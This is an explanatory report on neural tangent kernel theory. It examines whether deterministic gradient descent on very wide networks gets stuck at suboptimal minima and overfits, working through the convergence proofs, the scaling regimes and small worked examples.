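# Does gradient descent in the neural tangent kernel regime overfit at suboptimal minima?

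## The question and the concepts it rests on

In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, a very wide neural network trains almost as if its output were a linear function of its adjustable parameters. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler described this regime in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) for networks whose width grows without limit. According to one hypothesis, gradient descent, the standard training method, settles in poor solutions in this regime unless something random disturbs it, and those solutions overfit, meaning they match the training data closely but predict new data badly. The hypothesis combines claims about training, prediction and randomness, some of which could be true while others are false.

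### Networks and how they train

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x might be the pixel values of an image, and the parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts, often millions of them. The network is built from neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A popular choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The width m is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output.

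Training starts from n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ. The squared training loss measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

The loss is zero exactly when the network reproduces every label, and a function that does this is called an interpolant. Test error is the same kind of average over new examples from the same source. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) say a network overfits when its error on new data is much larger than its error on the training data. This comparison is not very informative for an interpolant, because its training error is zero and any nonzero test error is larger. This report therefore defines overfitting more narrowly, as fitting noise or accidental detail in the training data in a way that raises error on new data. Underfitting means missing the pattern even in the training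 examples.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and each step moves the parameters against it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. As η shrinks towards zero, the sequence of steps becomes a smooth path called gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Along this path the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L(θ)‖², so it never rises, and the path stops only where the gradient is zero. Theorists often study gradient flow first because finite steps can overshoot.

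Full-batch gradient descent uses all n examples at every step. This training is called "deterministic" because nothing is random after the starting weights are drawn. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random subset of the examples at each step. Its direction matches the full-batch direction on average but varies with the subset, and this variation is the usual source of noise in training.

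A global minimum is a setting of the parameters with the lowest loss the network can attain. A suboptimal local minimum has a higher loss, but no small change to the parameters lowers it. UBC's *Neural Tangent Kernels (+ etc)* (2022), a set of university lecture slides, gives about the smallest possible example: one ReLU neuron with a single weight w, which computes max(0, wx), and one training example, x = 1 with label 1. At w = 1, the loss is zero. At any negative w, the output is 0 and the loss is 1, and small changes to w don't alter either. Gradient descent that starts at w = −1 therefore stays there. So does SGD, since it has only one example to draw. The lecturer then asks separately whether training ever finds such points in a very wide network.

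### Exact fitting and kernel regression

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) assigned random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark, and trained several standard networks on them with SGD. The networks reached between 99.3% and 100% accuracy on the training images and about 10% on test images, the same as guessing.

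With the true labels and the same settings, one of these networks also reached 100% on the training images and classified about 86% of the test images correctly. A network can therefore fit its training data perfectly whether its predictions are good or useless. Classical statistics treated a perfect fit as a warning sign. A richer class of functions can capture more of the true pattern but also absorb more noise, so the statistician looks for a compromise between underfitting and overfitting. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the term "benign interpolation" for a perfect fit that still predicts well. They argue that its explanation remains incomplete because, although many theorists appeal to the simplicity of the solution that training selects, no theorem connects that kind of simplicity to good predictions in the way classical theorems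 did for simple classes of functions.

Simpler methods than neural networks can also fit their data exactly. One is kernel regression, which predicts by weighted similarity to the training examples. It needs a kernel K(x, x′), a function that scores how strongly two inputs are related, and it makes the prediction

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

with one weight αᵢ for each training example. To fit every label, one writes the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs in an n-by-n table H and solves the linear equations Hα = y. If the smallest eigenvalue of H is positive, a solution exists for any labels whatever, random ones included. Zhang and colleagues solved such a system for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without any preprocessing or any penalty on large weights, and got a test error of 1.2%.

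The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs, so it measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other. In the NTK regime, this kernel hardly changes during training, and the wide network behaves like kernel regression.

### The hypothesis and its four claims

In these terms, the hypothesis consists of four claims:

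1. Wide networks train in the linearised regime (another name for the NTK regime), staying close to their first-order expansion in the parameters around the starting point.
2. Deterministic training in this regime stops at a suboptimal minimum.
3. The solution it reaches overfits.
4. Noise in training, or feature learning, would have found something better.

Feature learning means that the network's internal representations of its inputs change substantially during training, which does not happen in the linearised regime. The four claims need separate evidence. For example, a wide network could reach a global minimum and still overfit, and noise could improve a network that never trained in the linearised regime.

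No author appears to have published all four claims together. The hypothesis does not come from Jacot and colleagues, who show that kernel gradient descent converges to a global minimum if the cost is convex in the network's outputs, as the squared loss is, and the kernel is positive definite. They mention overfitting as a reason to stop training early. In 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues extended the correspondence to networks of large but finite width, proving an equivalence with kernel regression. Critics of the theory do not necessarily complain of bad minima either. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the NTK limit leaves out feature learning and that small ordinary networks have outperformed their own tangent kernels.

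Parts of the fourth claim are easier to find in print. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites earlier findings that the randomness of SGD may lead to minima that generalise better than those of deterministic gradient descent. The case for feature learning is also familiar, though *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) cautions that an intermediate strength tends to perform best in practice, while earlier studies often suggest that stronger is better.

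The published work closest to the hypothesis as a whole concerns label-noise SGD, in which the trainer adds fresh random errors to the labels during training. *Shape Matters* (2020) studies one specific model with a known true answer. From a large starting point, gradient flow without noise trains in the kernel regime, and noiseless gradient descent does poorly in the experiments. SGD with enough label noise and a suitable learning-rate schedule recovers the true answer. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) proves how large the difference between label-noise SGD and gradient descent can be in overparameterised linear models, which have more parameters than examples. If the true rule depends on only κ of d input coordinates and training starts in the kernel regime, label-noise SGD needs κ ln d examples, up to constants and further logarithmic factors, while gradient descent needs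 a number proportional to d. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) describes a similar transition from the linearised regime to feature learning in two-layer linear networks.

These results support a version of the fourth claim in small, tractable models, but not the second claim as it stands. In the 2021 comparison, gradient descent in the kernel regime reaches zero training loss rather than getting stuck at a higher loss, but the solution it finds is the wrong one.

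### Two meanings of "suboptimal"

A solution is suboptimal in training if its training loss is above the global minimum, as with the neuron stuck at w = −1. A solution can also be suboptimal in prediction, meaning that it has zero training loss but another solution with zero training loss has lower test error. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with linear models. If such a model has more parameters than examples and the examples are linearly independent, infinitely many parameter settings fit the labels perfectly, and all of them are global minima. Some predict very badly, such as one deliberately chosen to fit random labels on the test inputs as well as the training labels.

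An example with four training points shows the difference. Suppose the true rule is y = x, and the training inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 have labels 0, 1, 3 and 3, so the third label is too high by one. The table compares five curves that a training procedure might return. Test error is the mean squared distance from the true rule at the inputs 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

| Curve | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|
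| Flat line at 1.75, the average label | 1.69 | 0.73 |
| Best straight line, 0.1 + 1.1x | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Straight segments joining the four points | 0 | 0.17 |
| The cubic through the four points | 0 | 0.43 |
| The same cubic plus 4x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) | 0 | 10.8 |

Training that got stuck at the flat line would be literally suboptimal, but it would also underfit, because the flat line fits neither the wrong label nor the upward trend in the data. The three curves with zero loss do fit the wrong label, which makes them less accurate between the training points. Training is not stuck at any of them, though, because the loss cannot go below zero. They differ only where there are no data, but they differ greatly there.

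The literal hypothesis therefore combines two conditions that do not usually occur together. High training loss is normally a sign that a network has learned too little from its examples, whereas overfitting is a sign that it has learned too much. Both can still occur at once. A curve could pass exactly through the wrong label at x = 2 and miss the other three points, and a large network could memorise some noise while failing to fit the rest of its data. But asserting both conditions requires evidence for each, and poor test results alone do not show that training got stuck.

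The straight line has a positive training loss but the lowest test error in the table. Stopping above zero training loss can help when some labels are wrong, which is the reasoning behind early stopping. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) uses "suboptimal" to describe flatter regions that generalise better than sharp minima, and SGD noise moves training into these regions. In that model, the noise improves generalisation only when training includes an explicit regularisation term (an added penalty). Without one, the noise slows training and leaves the final test error unchanged.

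The second and third claims are compatible if "suboptimal" means "suboptimal in prediction", and the question is then which interpolant training reaches. Kernel regression on the same four points gives a first idea of what this depends on. With the kernel K(x, x′) = 1 + min(x, x′), the equations Hα = y have the solution α = (−1, −1, 2, 0), and the prediction is exactly the curve of joined segments, with a test error of 0.17. With the kernel K(x, x′) = (1 + xx′)³, the prediction is the cubic, with a test error of 0.43. Both fits are exact and neither involves randomness, so the difference in test error comes entirely from the kernel.

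## The linearised regime: what it is and when it holds

The NTK depends on a network's current weights, so it normally changes during training. How much it changes depends on the network's width and output scale.

### The training equation

Let uᵢ(t) be the network's output on training input xᵢ at time t, and let u be the list of all n outputs. The algebra is simplest with the loss ½ Σᵢ (uᵢ − yᵢ)², which differs from the average squared loss only by a constant factor and so only changes the units of time. Gradient flow moves the parameters at the rate

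dθ/dt = −Σⱼ (uⱼ − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ; θ)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the output on xᵢ changes at the rate ∇f(xᵢ; θ) · dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

duᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ(t) (uⱼ − yⱼ), where Hᵢⱼ(t) = ∇f(xᵢ; θ(t)) · ∇f(xⱼ; θ(t))

or, for all the outputs at once,

du/dt = −H(t)(u − y)

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, by Arora, Du and colleagues, states this equation as a lemma. The entries of H(t) are the NTK values between pairs of training inputs. The equation is exact at any width, but it is generally hard to solve because H(t) depends on parameters that change during training.

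If H is constant, the equation is linear and has an exact solution:

u(t) − y = e^(−Ht) (u(0) − y)

The matrix H is symmetric, so the initial error splits into components along H's eigenvectors. A component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the others. The output on a new input x follows a similar equation, df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)(uⱼ − yⱼ), where K is the NTK.

### An example with two inputs

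Consider a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ · x)

The output weights aᵣ are random signs, +1 or −1, that stay fixed, and only the first-layer weights wᵣ train. This is the network of Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. If neuron r is active on x, meaning that wᵣ · x is positive, the gradient with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m, and otherwise it is zero. The kernel between two inputs is therefore their inner product times the fraction of neurons active on both. If the weights start as standard normal random numbers, this fraction approaches (π − φ)/2π as the width grows, where φ is the angle between the inputs. For inputs of length one,

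K(x, x′) = cos φ · (π − φ)/(2π)

Suppose there are two such training inputs, 60 degrees apart. Half the neurons are active on any single input, so the diagonal entries of H are 1/2. A third of the neurons are active on both inputs, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 1/2, so the off-diagonal entries are 1/6.

| H | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| x₂ | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2/3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1/3. If the outputs start at zero, the error shrinks as e^(−2t/3) for the labels (1, 1) and as e^(−t/3) for the labels (1, −1). At t = 3, about 14% of the error remains for (1, 1) and 37% for (1, −1). Equal labels are faster to fit because training on either input also moves the other output toward its label.

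The labels (1, 0) combine the two cases. The second output starts at its correct value of 0, but training on the first input raises it to 1/8 at about t = 2.1 before it returns to 0. The kernel also determines the predictions on new inputs. Halfway between the two training inputs, the trained network outputs about 1.08 for the labels (1, 1) and 0 for the labels (1, −1).

The same effect appears in real data. In experiments on two classes of MNIST or CIFAR images, Arora and colleagues found that the true labels lie much more along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues than random labels do. This explains why gradient descent takes longer to fit random labels.

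### Why the kernel stops changing

The example assumed that H is constant, which is nearly true if m is large. With the labels (1, −1), the error on each input sums to 3 over training. The gradient for each neuron contains the factor 1/√m, so every weight vector that is active on at least one input moves a total of about 3/√m. With 10,000 neurons that is 0.03, while the weights start with a typical size of 1.

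The outputs still move from 0 to 1 and −1. A neuron's effect on the output contains a second factor of 1/√m, so each neuron changes the output by an amount of order 1/m. The m changes are in a consistent direction, so their sum does not shrink with width.

They have much less effect on H, which depends only on which neurons are active on which inputs. When m is 10,000, a neuron can switch on or off for an input only if wᵣ · x started within 0.03 of zero, which is true of about 2.4% of the neurons. When m is a million, only about 0.24% of the neurons can switch. The proof in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) relies on the fact that H stays close to its starting value if most activation patterns do not change.

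Deeper networks behave similarly. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the weights shrank as 1/√m in the first and last layers and as 1/m between hidden layers. The theory guarantees that the change in the kernel shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, and the measured rate was closer to 1/m.

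### The kernel at infinite width

Jacot and colleagues proved several results about this kernel for fully connected networks of any depth. Their networks use the NTK scaling, in which the weights start as independent standard normal numbers and each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of inputs to that layer.

Their first theorem shows that the random kernel at the start of training converges to a deterministic one as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, one after another. The limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights and biases. The theorem requires a nonlinearity with bounded slope, such as the ReLU.

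A recursion over the layers gives the limiting kernel. It first needs the covariance Σ between a neuron's values, before the nonlinearity, on two inputs:

Σ⁽¹⁾(x, x′) = x · x′/d + β²

Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = E[σ(g(x)) σ(g(x′))] + β²

Here d is the number of input coordinates, β sets the strength of the biases (the constants that neurons add), σ is the nonlinearity, and g is a random Gaussian function with covariance Σ⁽ˡ⁾. The NTK, written Θ, then follows from

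Θ⁽¹⁾ = Σ⁽¹⁾

Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Θ⁽ˡ⁾ · Σ̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ + Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾

where Σ̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ is the expectation of σ′(g(x)) σ′(g(x′)), with the derivative of the nonlinearity in place of the nonlinearity.

The term Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ comes from training the last layer, and the product Θ⁽ˡ⁾ · Σ̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ comes from training all the layers below it. In the example with two inputs, without the biases and the division by d, the product equals the matrix in the table above. Training the output weights as well would add 1/2 to each diagonal entry and about 0.30 to each off-diagonal entry. The first layer would then account for half of each diagonal entry. Jacot and colleagues remark that lower layers keep contributing to learning even though each hidden activation changes less as the width grows. Training in the linearised regime therefore differs from training only the last layer, which would use the kernel Σ alone.

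The second theorem shows that the kernel stays at its starting limit throughout any fixed training period from 0 to T as the widths go to infinity. The proof assumes that the nonlinearity has a bounded second derivative, which rules out the ReLU, although the authors expected the result to hold without this assumption. It also requires the total training signal over the period to stay bounded. Squared loss satisfies this condition because the error never grows.

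They also proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite for inputs on the unit sphere if the network has at least one hidden layer and the nonlinearity is not a polynomial. H then has a positive smallest eigenvalue for any set of distinct inputs, which the proofs of convergence to zero training loss require. With a polynomial nonlinearity, the kernel can fail to be positive definite for some input dimensions.

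In a simulation with a four-layer network, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 training steps when the hidden layers had 500 neurons, and hardly at all when they had 10,000.

### Linear models and finite networks

Lee and colleagues described the same regime in terms of the parameters. They replaced the network with its first-order expansion around the starting parameters θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

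This model is linear in the parameters but generally not in x, because the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is a complicated function of the input. For squared loss, its parameters have an exact formula too. If J is the matrix whose rows are the starting gradients on the training inputs, then H = JJᵀ and

θ(t) − θ₀ = −Jᵀ H⁻¹ (I − e^(−Ht)) (u(0) − y)

One can therefore calculate the state of the linear model at any time without training it.

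Their main theorem compares this model with the real network. It assumes that the limiting kernel's smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is positive and that the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. With high probability, the outputs of the two models then differ by at most order 1/√m throughout training, whereas the second theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers only a fixed period. Their theorem also holds for gradient descent with finite steps.

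In experiments, the linear model closely tracked a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on 256 CIFAR images. It also tracked a wide residual network (one with connections that skip layers) on the full CIFAR-10 training set, even though that network was trained with SGD. The gap between the models shrank as the width increased and grew with the size of the dataset. The gap could become much larger late in training with cross-entropy, a common classification loss, because some outputs keep growing instead of settling at the labels.

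A general condition explains when the linear model should be accurate. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, compare how far the parameters must move with how quickly the gradients change along the way. Let D be the distance from θ₀ to the nearest parameters at which the linear model fits every label, s the smallest singular value of J, and C the largest change in J per unit of distance. If

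C · D ≤ s/4

then the real network has an interpolant close to that of the linear model. Since s² is the smallest eigenvalue of H at the start, a small eigenvalue makes the condition harder to meet in two ways: it lowers the right-hand side and can increase the distance D. Two nearly identical inputs with different labels cause exactly this problem. Widening the network under the NTK scaling helps because it reduces C.

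*On Exact Computation*, by Arora and colleagues, proves that the starting kernel of a finite-width ReLU network is close to its limit if the layers are wide enough. For a given pair of inputs of length at most one, the kernel value is within ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − δ, if every one of the L hidden layers has at least on the order of (L¹⁴/ε⁴) log(L/δ) neurons. The layers need not grow in any particular order. For three hidden layers and ε = 0.1, L¹⁴/ε⁴ is already about 48 billion, but the kernels in the experiments above were stable at widths of around 10,000, so the bound is sufficient but far from necessary.

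Their second result, the equivalence with kernel regression, applies to a network whose output is multiplied by a small number κ and whose hidden layers all have the same width m. For any test input of length one, with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, the fully trained network's prediction is within ε of that of kernel regression with the NTK. This requires 1/κ to be polynomial in 1/ε and log(n/δ), and m to be at least a polynomial in 1/κ, L, n, log(1/δ) and 1/λ0, where λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix.

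The multiplier κ is there because kernel regression starts from zero and a random network does not. Training corrects the network's random starting function at the training inputs, but part of it remains at other inputs. A small κ makes this remainder negligible. It also weakens the effect of each weight on the output, so the weights have to move further to fit the labels. This is one reason the required width grows with 1/κ.

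### Output scale

The effect of κ suggests that width is not all that matters. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any smooth model trains in the linearised regime, which they call "lazy training", if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor α.

A model with one parameter shows this. Let the output be α(w² − 1), with w starting at 1, where the output is zero, and let the label be 1. The model fits the label when w² = 1 + 1/α. Its tangent kernel, the square of the slope 2αw, grows over training by the factor 1 + 1/α. With α = 1 the kernel doubles, and with α = 100 it grows by 1%. At α = 100 the model is therefore almost linear over the range w covers in training, even though it is not a wide network.

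For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion. Training is lazy if the quantity

(initial error) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than one. In the example it equals 1/(2α). Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so the quantity falls as 1/α if the initial error stays bounded. Larger starting weights can have the same effect. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by four. The initial error stays bounded if the neurons start in pairs whose outputs cancel.

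This criterion also shows what width does. If a two-layer network multiplies the sum over its m neurons by a factor α(m), the expected value of the quantity is at most of order

1/√m + 1/(m α(m))

With the NTK scaling, α(m) = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the width m grows. With the mean-field scaling, α(m) = 1/m, the second term stays at 1 and the network need not become lazy. Chizat and colleagues tested both scalings on 100-dimensional inputs with labels from a network of three neurons. As m increased, the test error became high under the 1/√m scaling and stayed fairly close to zero under the 1/m scaling. Their convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 also lost accuracy when a larger output scale made them lazy.

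One of their theorems comes close to the hypothesis that training stops at a suboptimal minimum. If a lazy model has enough parameters to fit any outputs near its starting point, gradient flow converges to a global minimum. Otherwise it converges to a local minimum, and there may be a better solution further away. They observed this in a network of 50 neurons, trained on the expected loss over all possible inputs instead of a fixed training set. With large starting weights, the final loss stayed well above the level the same network reached from small weights. They used SGD, so a lack of randomness was not the cause. The result does not apply to the very wide networks in the hypothesis, which have enough parameters to fit all their training labels.

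### Wide networks that still learn features

An infinitely wide network can still learn features, because the scaling determines whether a wide network becomes linear. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) studies a family of scalings that specify how the initial weights, their multipliers and the learning rate depend on width.

The difference between the NTK and mean-field scalings already appears after one training step in a network with one hidden layer. The gradient reaches each hidden neuron through its output weight. Under the NTK scaling this weight has size 1/√m, so the neuron's activation changes by about 1/√m. Under the mean-field scaling the weight has size 1/m, but the learning rate is m times larger, so the activation's change does not shrink with width. Raising the learning rate to get the same effect under the NTK scaling would make training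 unstable, because if all m activations changed by a fixed amount in the directions of their output weights, the output would change by about √m.

Yang and Hu proved that for every scaling in their family that is stable and lets the output change, either the last hidden layer learns features in the infinite-width limit or the output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof covers networks of any depth with tanh or a smoothed ReLU as the nonlinearity, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with width.

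They also introduced the maximal-update parameterisation (μP), which lets every layer change as much as possible without instability. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. The table gives the relevant sizes, and those for the output weights include their multiplier. The learning rates are not directly comparable between rows because they apply to the trainable parameters before the multipliers are applied.

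| Scaling | Starting output weights | Learning rate | Change in each activation of the last hidden layer | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/√m | 1/m | 1/√m | Fixed kernel |
| NTK | 1/√m | constant | 1/√m | Fixed kernel |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 1/m | m | constant | Feature learning |
| μP | 1/m | constant | constant | Feature learning |

The standard scaling is the default in common software. Its learning rate must shrink as 1/m to keep very wide networks stable, and the limit is then a fixed kernel. Ordinary networks with this scaling can still learn features because their width is finite. A large learning rate can also take a network out of the linearised regime. Yang and Hu cite a simplified model in which this happens after a time that grows with the logarithm of the width, which is longer than the fixed training times in their theorem.

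*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that μP is the only stable scaling in this family that meets the paper's condition for feature learning throughout training, for almost every learning rate and sufficiently large width. The result also covers convolutional networks, transformers and adaptive training methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each parameter. The hypothesis's first claim, that wide networks train in the linearised regime, therefore holds for the NTK scaling and the standard scaling with a stable learning rate, but not for wide networks in general.

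### Disputes about activations and depth

In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) dispute the common conclusions that hidden activations stay fixed in the regime and that the kernel becomes useless in very deep networks.

On the first point, they trained two-layer ReLU networks on text and measured how far the last hidden layer's activations moved. At a width of 10,000, the activations as a whole moved 4.9 on average, while the largest change in any single activation was about 0.10. At a width of 30,000, these figures were 10.6 and 0.14. They also argue mathematically that the inner product between the last-layer activations for two inputs changes during training. They conclude that the division between lazy training and feature learning is too simple.

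Much of this disagreement comes from how one measures change. If each of m activations moves by 1/√m, the activation vector moves a distance of about 1 at any width, but its length is about √m, so its relative change vanishes as m grows. Yang and Hu divide the inner product by the width before taking the limit and St-Arnaud and colleagues do not, so both can be right. The experiment is weak evidence about the limit in any case, because the largest single change rose with width, while the theory predicts a fall.

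St-Arnaud and colleagues also object that Yang and Hu's results rely on networks without a nonlinearity. This may be a fair criticism of an experiment in which Yang and Hu found that word representations stay essentially random in the NTK limit. It does not affect their theorem about the two groups of scalings, because the theorem assumes a nonlinearity.

The second dispute concerns infinitely wide ReLU networks that also become very deep. After rescaling so that the kernel of any input with itself is 1, the kernel between any two different inputs on the unit sphere approaches 1/4 as the depth increases. A new input is then equally similar to every training example. Solving the kernel regression equations with these values, from a starting output of zero, gives the same prediction for every new input:

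(y₁ + … + yₙ)/(n + 3)

The network would fit all its training labels and predict roughly their average everywhere else.

St-Arnaud and colleagues accept this limit but show how to avoid it by restricting the depth according to how close together the training inputs are, and by stopping training early. As a dataset on the sphere grows, new inputs tend to lie nearer to some training example, and a network of suitable depth can still tell them apart. Early stopping prevents very small eigenvalues of H from making the predictions unstable. The width must also remain much larger than the depth, because earlier work they cite found that the kernel varies greatly between random initialisations when the depth is large relative to the width. Their theorem bounds how fast the predictions can grow with dataset size, but not the test error.

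## Why gradient descent reaches zero training error in this regime

The hypothesis's second claim, that deterministic training in the linearised regime stops at a suboptimal minimum of the training loss, is wrong for wide enough networks if every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix H is positive. If H were constant, the error would then go to zero, by the solution of the training equation. But a real network has finite width, and its kernel changes a little during training. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers infinite width and a fixed training period, so it doesn't rule out that small changes could build up over a long run and stop training early. Later proofs rule this out for networks that are wide enough.

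### What it takes to get stuck

Take the loss L = ½ Σᵢ (uᵢ − yᵢ)², and let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's output on the training inputs. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀ(u − y), and H = JJᵀ, so

‖∇L‖² = (u − y)ᵀ H (u − y) ≥ 2 λmin(H) L

where λmin(H) is the smallest eigenvalue of H at the current parameters. Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, starts from this inequality, which holds at any width. Gradient descent can stop only where the gradient is zero. If λmin(H) is positive, the gradient is zero only where the loss is zero too. Training can therefore get stuck at a positive loss only if H has a zero eigenvalue there.

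The single ReLU neuron stuck at w = −1 is an example. Its output does not change when w changes slightly, so H, a single number here, is zero. A wide network with random weights hardly ever starts in this position. Each neuron is active on a given input with probability 1/2, so the chance that all m neurons are inactive on it is 2^(−m), or about one in a million for 20 neurons.

Under gradient flow, the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², which gives

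dL/dt ≤ −2 λmin(H(t)) L

If λmin(H(t)) stays above λ0/2, half its value at infinite width, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−λ0 t). The hard part of the proof is showing that the eigenvalue stays above λ0/2.

### The proof for two-layer networks

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, by Simon Du and three co-authors, proves this for the two-layer ReLU network in the earlier example with two inputs. The proof assumes that only the first layer is trained, the inputs have length one and the labels are bounded. The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the proof has four steps.

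1. At the start, H is close to its infinite-width limit. Each entry of H is an average over m independent neurons, so its random error shrinks as 1/√m. At a width of order (n²/λ0²) log(n/δ), λmin(H) starts at ¾λ0 or more.

2. If no neuron moves far, H stays close to its starting value. Suppose every weight vector stays within a distance R of its start. A neuron can then switch on or off for an input x only if w · x started within R of zero, which has a probability of at most about 0.8R. Adding up the possible changes over all n² entries shows that H changes by at most about n²R/δ. If R is a small constant times δλ0/n², the change is less than λ0/4, and λmin(H) stays above λ0/2.

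3. If λmin(H) stays above λ0/2, no neuron moves far. Each weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) ‖u − y‖, and ‖u − y‖ falls at least as fast as e^(−λ0 t/2). The total movement over all time is therefore at most 2√n ‖u(0) − y‖/(λ0√m).

4. The limit on movement depends on the eigenvalue, and the eigenvalue depends on the limit on movement. To break the circle, suppose that some neuron does move a distance R, and consider the first time this happens. Up to that time the eigenvalue was above λ0/2, so the neuron cannot have moved further than the total in step 3. In a wide enough network this total is less than R, which is a contradiction.

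The last step determines the width. The total movement is less than R if m is at least of order n⁵‖u(0) − y‖²/(λ0⁴δ²). The squared starting error is at most of order n/δ with probability 1 − δ, so the requirement becomes

m of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³)

At this width, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖u(t) − y‖² ≤ e^(−λ0 t) ‖u(0) − y‖² for all t

The theorem requires λ0 to be positive, which holds whenever no two inputs are parallel. A version in which both layers train requires a width larger by a logarithmic factor. For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, λ0 is 1/3, and the theorem guarantees that the squared error falls at least as fast as e^(−t/3). With a constant kernel, the slowest component of the squared error falls as e^(−2t/3). The guaranteed rate is half that because the proof allows the eigenvalue to drop by half.

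The same width is enough for gradient descent with finite steps if the learning rate η is at most of order λ0/n². Each step then multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ0/2. The proof must account for overshooting and for neurons that switch in the middle of a step. It treats the few neurons that could switch as a small disturbance.

For n = 1,000 and λ0 = 0.1, the required width, n⁶/λ0⁴, is 10²², ignoring constants. Guaranteeing a 99% chance of success multiplies this by a million. The learning rate would be about 10⁻⁷, and each step would reduce the squared error by about five parts in a billion. These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and the paper uses the simplest probability bounds to keep the proof clean. In its experiments on 1,000 random inputs with random labels, wider networks trained faster, fewer of their neurons switched, and their weights moved less, which is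 consistent with the mechanism.

The theorem contradicts the second claim, at least for networks this wide. Full-batch training has no gradient noise, so δ refers only to the draw of the starting weights. That draw matters because it brings H close to its limit at the start.

### A computer-checked proof

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote a version of this argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem covers gradient flow in two-layer networks with a smooth, bounded nonlinearity such as tanh, where both layers train and the biases stay fixed. The neurons start in pairs with opposite output weights, so the network's initial output is zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, the flow exists, is unique, and reduces the squared error at least as fast as e^(−λ0 t/2). The current version of the work proves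 the limit on how far neurons move, which an earlier version assumed, by the same kind of contradiction as in step 4 above.

The theorem has explicit constants, so Zhu could calculate the widths it requires. For 16 random inputs in 8 dimensions, λ0 was between about 0.05 and 0.07, and the required width is 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, it is 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶. Almost all of this width is needed to keep the kernel stable during training, since getting the initial kernel close to its limit takes fewer than 10⁹ neurons. In numerical examples, a sharper estimate of the random variation made the width needed for the initial kernel 36 to 121 times smaller, which barely affects the total.

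Zhu also gives an example without a random start, in which every tanh neuron begins with zero weights and zero bias. The kernel matrix is then the matrix of inner products between the inputs. It has a zero eigenvalue whenever there are more inputs than input dimensions, so the guarantee fails for most datasets.

### Deep networks

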